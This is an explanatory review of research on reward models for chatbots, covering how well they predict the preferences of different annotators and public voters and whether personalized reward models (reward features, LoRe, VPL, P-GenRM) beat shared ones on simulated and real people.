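A new dataset differs in its prompts, responses and instructions as well as its annotators. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its preferred responses 389, while Anthropic's average 162 and 56. HelpSteer3 also combines graded judgments from several annotators, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the better response. Le and colleagues acknowledge that these differences occur together and that their experiments can't separate them. Anthropic's training set is also larger, with about 115,000 comparisons to HelpSteer3's 18,000.

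A reward model can be tested on labelers who contributed to its training data or on new labelers, and each group can judge comparisons from that data or new ones. For the HelpSteer3 model, results are available for only two of these four combinations.

| Who judges | HelpSteer3 comparisons | Anthropic comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's annotators | 79.3% | Unknown |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Unknown | 61.0% |

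On the existing data, if NVIDIA's annotators judged Anthropic's comparisons, the model could match them 61% of the time, which would mean the change of people explains none of the drop, or 79% of the time, which would mean the people and their instructions explain all of it. A team could test one of the missing combinations of annotators and comparisons by paying either group to relabel about a thousand of the other's comparisons. To isolate the annotators' preferences, it would also have to give both groups the same instructions.

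CoVal's follow-up is closer to this design because both groups judged new responses to prompts from the same set. Its small difference between groups is therefore better evidence about people than the much larger differences between datasets, even though its participants were a narrower sample than readers might expect from "31 countries".

### Votes by ordinary chatbot users

Chatbot Arena voters differ even more from the usual labeling workforce. Anyone can type their own prompt on the site, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters take no agreement test and follow no researcher's rubric.

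Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 16,038 votes from 6,120 users and tested reward models on the votes that weren't ties. The best reward model matched 66.6% of individual votes, but ranking the 20 chatbots in the data by its scores gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the users' ranking. Many individual errors cancel out when a ranking averages over hundreds of votes per chatbot.

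They also used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same chatbot and put them on the site, where users cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of how much users liked the chatbot trained with it. The rank correlations look much more impressive but had almost no predictive value. The experiment was small, with only nine reward models and one base chatbot, but it is a good reason to prefer accuracy on individual votes to agreement with a crowd.

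More recent reward models do better on these votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its models with earlier ones on the same votes and on RewardBench, a standard test whose pairs include correct and buggy versions of code.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Public votes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier open models | 89.0–95.1% | 59.2–64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.2% | 65.3% |
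| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (Qwen3 version) | 93.7% | 70.6% |

The smallest new model did worse than all eight earlier models on RewardBench but better than all of them on public votes, so a high score on a curated test is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary users. The earlier models' scores differed by roughly 30 points between the two tests, but that gap doesn't measure how far users differ from researchers, because spotting buggy code is much easier than choosing between two competent chatbots.

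The new models' training data is relevant to annotator calibration because the human annotators followed a strict protocol, with guidelines for each comparison and a required web search when checking facts. Language models then labeled far more data, using the annotators' judgments as examples. Even so, the reward models predicted unscreened users' preferences better than their predecessors had. This doesn't show that the guidelines helped, because the researchers also trained on 26 million comparisons. Their pool drew on more than 40 public sources, which may have included votes from similar users.

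Even among public votes, accuracy depends heavily on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested one proprietary and one public reward model on votes with a clear winner.

| Subject | Votes | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The proprietary model was at least 13 points more accurate on math than on any other subject. The samples are small, and the math figure has a margin of about six points, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. A plausible reason is that math answers are often either right or wrong, so taste matters less. The same reward model would seem better at predicting people's preferences on a site whose users asked more math questions.

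Accuracy also depends on which chatbots wrote the responses. *CHARM* (2025) compared five popular reward models with Chatbot Arena's ratings and found that the models systematically scored some chatbots' responses higher than users' votes justified. A test with many responses from an overrated chatbot would show lower accuracy even if the voters stayed the same.

It is also impossible to calculate how often two users would agree on a public vote, because each vote comes from the person who wrote the prompt and normally nobody else judges the same comparison. Without that figure, an accuracy of 70.6% could be close to the highest possible or well below it. Researchers also can't tell whether the errors are concentrated in a particular group of users, since the 6,120 people in the test cast fewer than three votes each on average. Checking this requires datasets with many choices per person,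 such as PRISM and Community Alignment.

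## Annotator-specific reward models and tests on simulated raters

When a dataset has many choices from each person, researchers can train an annotator-specific reward model, which adds a few parameters or inputs for each person. They can then check whether these additions improve the model's predictions. If they do, people's preferences differ in a way a model can learn. If there is no improvement, people may want the same things, or the model may have too little data about each person or represent them poorly.

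In the earlier example with two types of labelers, the best shared reward model scores 85.2% on unscreened labelers. A model given each labeler's type could reach 90%, a gain of 4.8 points. Among screened labelers, fewer of whom are type B, the gain would be 2.6 points. A smaller gain on screened labelers than on unscreened ones would therefore be evidence that the screen had removed differences in taste.

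Carelessness can't easily produce such a gain. A labeler who often answers at random is harder to predict, but the best guess about each answer is the same as for a careful labeler with the same taste. Personal terms raise accuracy only if they reverse the shared model's prediction on some comparisons and turn out to be right. (A lazy habit such as always picking the longer answer would still look like a preference.)

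### How the reward-feature model works

Barreto and colleagues score a response y to a prompt x for a person h as

r_h(x, y) = φ₁(x, y)w₁ + φ₂(x, y)w₂ + … + φ_d(x, y)w_d

The φ's are reward features, numbers that describe the response and are the same for everyone. The w's are person h's weights, positive for features the person likes and negative for features they dislike. The score is the inner product of the φ's and the w's. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts scores into probabilities as usual.

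Suppose there are two features, detail and playfulness. For the prompt "Explain inflation to a ten-year-old", response A scores 0.9 on detail and 0.2 on playfulness, while response B scores 0.3 and 0.6. Ana gives detail a weight of 3 and playfulness a weight of 1, while Ben gives them weights of −1 and 2.

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
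| Ana (3, 1) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Ben (−1, 2) | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 20% |
| Average of the two (1, 1.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 50% |

The average weights predict a coin flip, although neither Ana nor Ben is indifferent.

The real model learns its features from the raters' choices. A language model outputs d numbers instead of the usual one, and an optimizer adjusts the language model and every rater's weights together to fit those choices. The only addition to the data is an anonymous ID for each rater. For a new person, Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and fit only the weights, using a few of that person's choices. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

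A single choice isn't enough to determine a rater's weights. If Carla picks A over B, then, noise aside, 0.6w₁ must exceed 0.4w₂. She might love detail, or she might dislike playfulness. If she next picks the more playful of two equally detailed responses, w₂ must be positive, so w₁ must be positive too. With dozens of features, it takes more choices to narrow down the weights.

The learned features needn't each match a clear quality such as "detail". Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that in this kind of model, one can mix the features together and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction.

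The features also depend on who the training raters were. If every rater valued detail three times as much as playfulness, a single feature combining the two in that ratio would fit them all. No weight on that feature could capture the tastes of Ben, who dislikes detail but likes playfulness. Selecting raters with similar tastes could therefore leave the model unable to adapt to the people who were screened out, however many choices they supplied.

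### Other ways to represent a person

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same model, *LoRe*, at about the same time. The main difference is that LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a dislike needs a feature of its own. Eldagla and colleagues tested the effect of this constraint on simulated users with opposed tastes. With one feature, LoRe scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing, while their own model, which allows negative weights, scored 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%, because one feature can be the reverse of the other.

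*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) arrived at the same design. It reports that five choices from a new user, simulated by a language model, were enough for the design to outperform a standard reward model.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that adapts to new people without fitting weights for them. It uses an encoder, a network that takes several of a person's past choices and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers describing that person. The reward model uses a sample from this distribution as an extra input when it scores a response. Training improves the predictions while penalizing distributions that are far from a shared starting distribution. If a person's past choices are ones that nearly everyone would make,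 the distribution should stay wide, indicating that the model has little information about that person so far.

In-context methods are simpler still because they need no further training. Researchers put some of a person's choices into a chatbot's prompt and ask the chatbot to predict the next one.

### Simulated users with thirteen likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. They took prompts and pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length, its share of adverbs, its share of vowels and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater likes or dislikes each property and always prefers the response with the higher total, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible raters. A rater likes any one property with probability p. Raters disagree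 most at p = 0.5, and hardly at all as p approaches 1.

The researchers trained on 20 to 100 simulated raters, normally 60 with p = 0.7, and tested on 500 held-out users. The reward-feature model was not given the 13 properties and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. A non-adaptive baseline, an ordinary reward model built from the same two-billion-parameter language model, matched the held-out users' choices 62.6% of the time. The table shows the reward-feature model's accuracy with 32 features.

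| Choices from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With ten choices, the personalized model beat the shared baseline model by about eight points, but with five or fewer it did worse than the baseline. A model like Eldagla and colleagues', which starts from the average person's weights and learns only how each individual departs from them, should fall less far below the baseline with so few choices. The jump between five and ten choices is oddly steep, and may partly reflect differences between runs, because the researchers added the three smallest sizes as an extension of the original experiment.

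Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, consistent with the bound on raters. More disagreement among users hurt the baseline but had almost no effect on the reward-feature model with at least 32 features. The researchers also had both models pick the best of up to 40 new responses to each prompt. The simulated users preferred the reward-feature model's picks more often, and its lead grew with the number of responses.

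Other adaptive methods did badly with ten choices per user. Refitting the last layer of the ordinary reward model for each user gave 62.9%, no real improvement on the baseline. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without telling raters apart can't capture how people differ. That fits the worry about screening, but the method may also have done badly because it had to learn 1,024 weights per user from only ten choices. A more complicated personalized model scored 55.4%.

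Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the ten choices in their prompts. The researchers suspect that both chatbots ignored the examples and relied on their own judgment of quality. In a follow-up, the researchers simulated a user who always preferred the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini matched this user 63.4% of the time with no examples and 62.0% with ten. Both chatbots date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

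### How much disagreement the simulation assumes

The baseline's low score follows almost entirely from the choice of p. At p = 0.7, a typical user likes about 9.1 of the 13 properties and dislikes 3.9. The best shared model would simply add up all 13. If the properties vary independently and by similar amounts, the correlation ρ between this model's score differences and the typical user's is (9.1 − 3.9)/13, or 0.4. The chance that they favor the same response is then roughly

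1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 63%. Averaged over all users it is about 64%, so the real baseline, at 62.6%, was already close to the limit for any shared model.

By the same calculation, two simulated users agree on only about 55% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% for InstructGPT's screened labelers. For simulated users to agree 72.6% of the time, p would have to be about 0.9. The best shared model would then score about 82%, leaving 18 points of room for improvement instead of 36. Even 18 points overstates the room for personalization to improve on it, because simulated users never make mistakes and disagree only over taste, whereas some of the real labelers' disagreement must be carelessness.

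In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues tested the effect of training on an unrepresentative group of raters. They kept the held-out users at p = 0.65 and drew the training raters from populations with other values of p. The mismatch lowered both models' accuracy, but it reduced the baseline's accuracy much more, particularly when the training raters were deeply divided.

None of the simulated raters had to pass a screen, although one would be easy to add. Suppose the researchers like all 13 properties and hire only users who match them on at least 75% of comparisons. By the formula above, a user with one dislike matches them 82% of the time and a user with two dislikes 74%, so only users with at most one dislike are hired. At p = 0.7, that is about 6% of users. A shared model that learned the researchers' taste would match screened users about 85% of the time and everyone else far less,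 for an average of 64% across the whole population. At p = 0.9, 62% of users would pass, and the gap between the screened group and the whole population would shrink from 21 points to 7. The simulation could show how a screen works, but the size of the effect would depend on the researchers' choice of p.

### Reward models as stand-ins for people

For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the invented users with existing reward models, each trained on human preferences. They used eight public reward models to label UltraFeedback's pairs, and they also used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models had already scored every response. In each round, they left out one reward model, trained their personalized model on the choices of the others, and then adapted it to the missing one using 50 of its choices. The personalized model matched or clearly beat the baselines in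 most cases.

Before training, however, the researchers removed from both the training and test sets every example on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority. They explain that each reward model reflects an average over many people, so the models tend to agree, which could make it pointless to tell them apart. Removing these examples is a reasonable way to test whether a method can find differences, but it also limits any shared model to low accuracy.

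With eight reward models, the remaining examples are split 5–3 or 4–4. On a 5–3 split, a scorer that always sides with the majority matches the eight models 62.5% of the time on average. On a 4–4 split, the leave-one-out procedure always leaves seven models divided 4–3 against the missing one, so a shared model that perfectly predicted their majority would be wrong every time. With ten reward models, perfectly predicting the majority would give 70% accuracy on a 7–3 split and zero on a 5–5 split.

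The held-out simulated rater may also have been unusually easy to learn, because six of the eight reward models come in pairs from the same developers, and leaving one out often kept a closely related model in the training data. On the other hand, Barreto and colleagues expect individual people to differ more than these averages do, which would increase the advantage of personalization. That is plausible, but confirming it would require data from individuals.

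Poddar and colleagues report results with and without this kind of filter on an artificial dataset about pets. Two simulated groups both like birds best and rabbits least but rank dogs and cats in opposite order, so they disagree on one of the six possible pairings.

| Comparisons tested | Shared reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| All pairings | 94.9% | 100% |
| Dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |

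Removing the pairings on which everyone agrees raises the benefit of personalization from 5 points to 37, although the two groups' tastes haven't changed.

The same researchers built a second test from UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 pairs, with one simulated user who cares only about helpfulness and another who cares only about honesty. They dropped every pair on which the two agreed or had no preference, leaving about 4,000. On each of those, a shared model must be right about one user and wrong about the other, so it averages 50%. The shared model scored 49.8% in the test, and VPL scored 74.8%. If VPL had no advantage on the discarded pairs, its 25-point gain would shrink to about 1.6 points over the full dataset, or somewhat more if ties are left out.

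This filter does the opposite of NVIDIA's, which drops the comparisons annotators disagree on most. In the example with two types of labelers, keeping only contested comparisons would increase the gain from personalization to 24 points, up from 4.8, while removing them would reduce it to zero.

### Larger simulated populations

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset that uses ten reward models to simulate thousands of users. Each simulated user's score for a response is a weighted average of the ten models' scores. The researchers collected responses from eight strong chatbots, hoping that people would choose between the responses on taste rather than quality.

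Zollo and colleagues compared these users, simulated with weighted reward models, with a common alternative, asking a model to judge responses as a person with a given description would. The most popular response won a majority of votes on about half of the prompts with the weighted reward models, but on close to 90% with the described personas. The prompts and responses were the same, so the level of disagreement depended on how the researchers simulated people. They say they don't claim to depict human behavior faithfully.

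Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on this population, using nine choices from each new user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues later ran a similar comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). The table gives accuracy on users absent from training.

| Simulated users | Shared model, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared model, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
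|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Moderately diverse | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| Nearly uniform | 93.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 92.5% |

In the first experiment, LoRe scored about seven points higher than the shared model among the most diverse users and three points higher among the most similar. In the second, it scored lower than the shared model in every comparison. VPL and two other personalized methods also scored lower than the shared model when Lee and colleagues averaged results over old and new users. Only their own method scored higher.

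Bose and colleagues fitted a single layer on top of a fixed reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained a whole language model, which gave them a stronger shared baseline. Eldagla and colleagues learned from LoRe's developers that its released preprocessing code had a bug, which may also have affected the earlier figures.

These simulated users differ by design, yet four personalized methods failed to achieve higher average accuracy than a good shared model. So if personal weights don't improve predictions about real people, that doesn't show that the people agree.

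The first experiment also suited LoRe unusually well. Each simulated user's weights are non-negative and add up to one, as LoRe assumes. The comparisons were also easy, because each one paired a user's favorite of the eight responses with their least favorite. This helps explain why even the shared model reached 86% accuracy on users whom the researchers call very diverse.

### Planted preferences as a control

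Simulation is most useful for checking a method before applying it to people. One check is whether the method shows a benefit when there is nothing to personalize. Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on a single simulated user, and it scored 77.2%, compared with 77.0% for the shared model. They also reversed some of the choices that VPL used to identify each user. VPL stayed ahead of the shared model with a quarter of the choices reversed, but lost its advantage at half, when the choices no longer carried information about the user.

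Eldagla and colleagues instead built strong differences into simulated users to test whether their model would find them. They created 60 users with likes and dislikes across ten concepts and had them all judge the same responses. Users held opposite preferences on 37% of the pairs. The best single set of weights scored 52.2%, while each user's own weights scored 91.1%. Using a user's own weights instead of another randomly chosen user's raised accuracy by 40 points on average.

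The researchers also added an artificial preference to the data from PRISM, which records the choices of 1,500 people in 75 countries. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the dataset has enough choices per person to reveal a difference of that strength. They caution that weaker preferences, or ones their model represents poorly, could still go unnoticed. On the choices people actually made in PRISM and Community Alignment, a stranger's weights did about as well as the person's own.

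## Annotator-specific reward models tested on real people

The reported benefit of annotator-specific reward models on real people's choices ranges from nothing to nearly nine percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit, and their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, allows the cleanest comparison. The studies that found a benefit compared models that differ in more than personalization. Some also used comparisons chosen to be divisive or left it unclear whether the test people had supplied training data.

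### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM's 1,500 participants filled in a survey, wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and then held about six conversations each, many about values or controversial subjects. At each turn they scored several responses from 1 to 100, and researchers who use the data convert these scores into pairwise choices. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people usually didn't judge the same responses, and nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed.

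Community Alignment, whose annotators had to rely solely on their own opinion, is larger, with 15,000 participants in five countries. The most active participants made hundreds of choices each, which gives a personalized model much more data to learn from.

Recruitment matters because people who had passed an agreement test would probably differ less from one another. Lee and colleagues describe PRISM's participants as crowdworkers. Neither they nor Eldagla and colleagues say much more about recruitment or mention an agreement test. The participants were probably unscreened, but these descriptions are too brief to confirm it.

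Researchers then apply their own filters. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language data from people in Community Alignment with at least 50 usable pairs and sampled 200 of them, who had a median of 225 pairs each. They set no minimum for PRISM and kept 1,029 people, who had a median of 15 held-out pairs each. Requiring 50 pairs selects for persistence rather than taste, although persistent people may also be more careful than average.

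### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Reward Basis Decomposition starts from an existing reward model, which represents each prompt and response as an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The method leaves that model unchanged and learns a few directions in the space of embeddings, which act like the reward features described earlier. Each person's weights on them are the sum of two parts:

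person's weights = population's weights + person's deviation

In the earlier example with Ana and Ben, the population's weights on detail and playfulness would be (1, 1.5). Ben's weights were (−1, 2), so Ben deviates from the population by (−2, 0.5). Training penalizes large deviations and applies a separate penalty to the population's weights.

Setting every deviation to zero leaves an ordinary shared reward model that used the same data and embeddings. The difference in accuracy between the two versions therefore measures what the deviations add.

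On Community Alignment, the personal part of the model added nothing measurable. The original reward model scored 64.0% and the fitted one about 67%, but the fitted versions with and without the personal part differed by only 0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. To check whether the penalty had suppressed real differences, Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and found no gain at any of them. They also found no gain among the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

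They also tested the model on people who had supplied no training data. They fitted it to 140 people, froze the directions and the population's weights, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60.

| Choices from each new person | Original reward model | Shared part only | With personal part | Effect of personal part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
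| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting the model to new people never helped. Its shared part beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on new people and by 3.0 points on the people it was fitted to.

Eldagla and colleagues ran a check similar to InstructGPT's cross-validation, but with far more people. They divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's held-out choices, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction. Changing the people reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about 1%, compared with about an eighth for InstructGPT. The difference must be partly because each of the about 470 people in each half contributed very little of the training data,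 whereas each of InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers contributed enough for the model to pick up individual habits.

The PRISM results are similar. The shared direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and a person's own weights did no better than a stranger's.

A transfer test complicates the apparent evidence that people want much the same things. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the direction learned on PRISM to Community Alignment, it scored 59.8%, below both the original reward model (63.6%) and Community Alignment's own direction (70.5%) on the same choices. If the PRISM direction had captured what people generally want from a chatbot, it should have improved on the original model. Some of what each dataset's participants appear to share must come from the prompts, the responses or the instructions. Community Alignment's organizers generated its responses to be more varied than usual,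 which could make this transfer especially hard.

### What the missing benefit rules out

Eldagla and colleagues say their result shows only what this method can recover from these embeddings and this amount of data, not that individual preferences are absent.

The artificial preference mentioned earlier shows the limits of the PRISM result. The researchers created it by altering the real PRISM embeddings so that two groups of people had exactly opposite tastes along one direction. With 15 pairs per person, personal weights then predicted 88% of choices, while a single global direction predicted 57%.

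The planted signal was very strong, though. It was half the size of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings, and the only other strength tested was eight times larger. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for about 1/64 of such a difference, so even the weaker signal was roughly 32 times that size. Real tastes probably spread across several directions and show up faintly in each. The control therefore rules out two sharply opposed groups on PRISM, but not ordinary differences in taste.

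The Community Alignment result is more precise because each person made more choices. With an uncertainty of 0.19, the gain of 4.8 points in the earlier example with two types of labelers would be easy to detect. If only 2% of people were type B, or four out of 200, the gain would be about 0.3 points and easy to miss. A reward model could therefore be badly wrong about a few people in the sample even if personal weights don't visibly raise the average.

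The embeddings may be another obstacle. They come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training does little to preserve features whose effects cancel out on average because people disagree about them. The embeddings do keep some of this information, since the method recovered several planted differences in style. But even in the fully simulated population, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction.

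### A formatting error that looked like generalization

When Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of LoRe, the similar method with non-negative weights, they found an error in its released code. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected response as a list, so rejected responses appeared inside brackets and quotation marks in the reward model's input. The model could pick the preferred response from this formatting alone.

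LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to about 59% when Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way. That was no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

A test on new people would not have caught this error. The brackets marked everyone's rejected responses, so accuracy would have been just as high for people who had supplied no training data, and personal weights would not have improved it. Widely shared preferences would produce the same results. The best sign of the error was the high accuracy itself, because agreement rates among InstructGPT's labelers imply a ceiling below 87% for a shared model, and there is no reason to expect much more agreement about value-laden prompts.

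The code's baseline was also wrong. It loaded the original reward model without its scoring layer and used part of an internal layer instead, so anyone who ran it would have compared LoRe with almost arbitrary numbers. Eldagla and colleagues are the only source for these errors, and for the claim that LoRe's developers privately confirmed the formatting bug.

With both errors corrected, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its Community Alignment training pairs but about 61% on held-out pairs, three points below the original reward model, because it had memorized the training choices. With only one direction, which gave it little capacity to memorize, it nearly matched the original model.

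### People seen and unseen in training

Lee and colleagues report separate accuracies for people who were in the training data and people who weren't. They used 623 people of each kind from PRISM and paired the highest-scored response in each interaction with the lowest-scored one. The model adapted to each new person using about ten of their choices, and the researchers tested it on about nine more.

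They also used the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They picked 40 labelers with at least 50 judgments each, trained on 20, and held out the other 20, who supplied 50 choices each for adaptation. All 40 had passed OpenAI's agreement screen, so the held-out labelers were screened too. For the summary data, the table gives results with 150 choices from each training labeler.

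| Reward model | Summaries, seen | Summaries, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 61.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 62.3% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

On the summaries, the shared model was 1.1 points less accurate for new labelers, a loss of about a tenth of its advantage over guessing and close to the eighth that InstructGPT's reward models lost. On PRISM, the shared model lost no accuracy for new participants, again probably because each seen participant supplied only about nine training choices, compared with 150 from each summary labeler. A small gap between seen and unseen people may therefore only show that nobody supplied enough data for the model to learn their habits.

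Lee and colleagues' method beat the shared model by 1.4 points on new PRISM participants and 2.0 points on new summary labelers. The summary labelers were screened, which might reduce the gain by removing differences in taste, but they also supplied five times as many choices for adaptation, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the screen.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from information about the person. The method represents each person as a probability distribution and trains with a loss that counts uncertain predictions less. When the researchers replaced this loss with the standard one, accuracy on new PRISM participants fell to 58.1%, below that of the shared model, even though the method still used personal weights. The method's lead over its best rival was also largest, at 1.9 points, when each new person had supplied only one choice, which gave the model the least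 information about them. Better training of the shared part could explain much of the gain, and a test with a stranger's weights would help separate the two effects.

Some researchers predict ratings instead of choices. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) predicted how individual annotators would rate the toxicity, offensiveness or politeness of a text, the safety of a chatbot conversation, or how well a doctor communicates. Their model uses each annotator's identity and demographics and has subnetworks that can specialize in different groups.

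They tested on new texts but allowed the same annotators to appear in training and test data. The overlap was between 85% and 92% on four datasets and 40% on the toxicity data, and their main results don't separate familiar annotators from new ones. In every demographic group in the toxicity data, their model had smaller errors than every alternative, including a text-only model that predicted each text's average rating. This dataset had the least overlap, so demographic information may help predict new people's ratings.

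However, gains on ratings may not carry over to reward models. A personal term can easily capture that someone rates every comment one point more toxic than others do. In a pairwise comparison, that severity cancels out because only the difference between two scores matters, so personal terms help only if people disagree about which response is better.

### Comparisons chosen to divide judges

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena votes. From PRISM they took every possible pair of responses within a turn, except those with nearly equal scores. They kept people with at least five pairs, used a chatbot to select prompts on which personal taste could matter, then kept only pairs on which five chatbot judges strongly disagreed. This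 left 131 Arena users (89 reserved for testing) and 723 PRISM participants (378 reserved for testing). Selecting pairs that divide judges probably lowers the accuracy of any shared model, as similar filters did in the simulations.

Their method has a chatbot guess why a person made earlier choices. It keeps the guesses that best predict the person's other choices and turns them into a short description, or persona. They compared this with an ordinary reward model trained on all the data except the test pairs. That data included other choices by the test people, so these people weren't strictly unseen.

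Giving the reward model personas made no reliable difference. With an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy went from 64.3% to 63.1% on PRISM and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Arena. Adding examples of the person's earlier choices gave 62.7% on PRISM and 69.7% on Arena. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that even their improvements are within the margins of error, and they recommend the method mainly for chatbots that act as judges without further training. One such judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, improved from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM when its prompt included a person's earlier choices. It could have gained that much by learning what participants in general prefer, so another participant's choices might have helped too.

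The personas were fairly generic. Ryan and colleagues had a chatbot compare each one with what a PRISM participant had said they wanted. With the largest model, personas strongly matched the statement of the participant they were meant to describe 56% of the time, and a random participant's statement about 46% of the time.

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported clearer gains on the same benchmark. Their model reads three of a person's earlier choices, writes a description of the person and a weighted list of criteria for the current prompt, and scores each response against those criteria. They argue that one fixed description isn't enough, because the same person may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

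| Eight-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 67.2 ± 2.1% | 63.3 ± 0.6% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 ± 1.9% | 65.3 ± 0.6% |
| P-GenRM, 32 sets of criteria for the person | 75.6 ± 1.6% | 67.7 ± 0.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 sets for the person and 8 from similar people | 75.9 ± 1.7% | 68.1 ± 0.7% |

The margins are standard errors, so the basic gains of 5.5 and 2.0 points are roughly two to two and a half standard errors. Most of the further improvement comes from running the model many times and averaging the scores. Using criteria from similar people adds very little.

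Zhang, Lin and colleagues don't say whether they kept the people they tested on out of training. They may have followed the benchmark's split by user, but they describe their evaluation data as covering all 131 Arena users and 720 PRISM participants. Besides being personalized, their model differs from the shared one in that it writes out its reasoning, which it learned to do partly from examples by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model.

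A separate test of P-GenRM used people who were certainly new, but it didn't use their actual choices. Six chatbots answered questions from an online forum. Three models, two of them among those six, scored the answers using criteria drawn from each asker's explanation. The test then measured how closely reward models reproduced the resulting ranking of the chatbots. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, and a chatbot judge almost 30 times larger scored 0.619. That difference is the smallest the test can register, because it ranks six chatbots in each of three subject areas.

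### Personal criteria without personal choices

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a confusingly similar name, uses the same forum questions. It contains 2,830 questions, one per user, along with criteria drawn from each user's explanation of what they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark counts the first response as preferred, but the users never saw either one.

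Every user is new to the reward models, but the test measures whether a model can infer a person's criteria, which is only indirectly related to what that person would choose. Without any information about the user, the best models reached 70% to 76% accuracy, depending on the subject. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the criteria.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to truly personal preferences. The near-perfect score shows that the criteria identify the intended response, but not that the users would have chosen it 98% of the time. Gemini wrote the responses to follow or avoid those criteria, so the task should be easy for a model that can read the criteria.

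The accuracy without criteria is more informative. If the criteria were purely personal, this accuracy would be close to 50%. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria overlap with what anyone would want. In one example, a user asking about a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would consider good advice.

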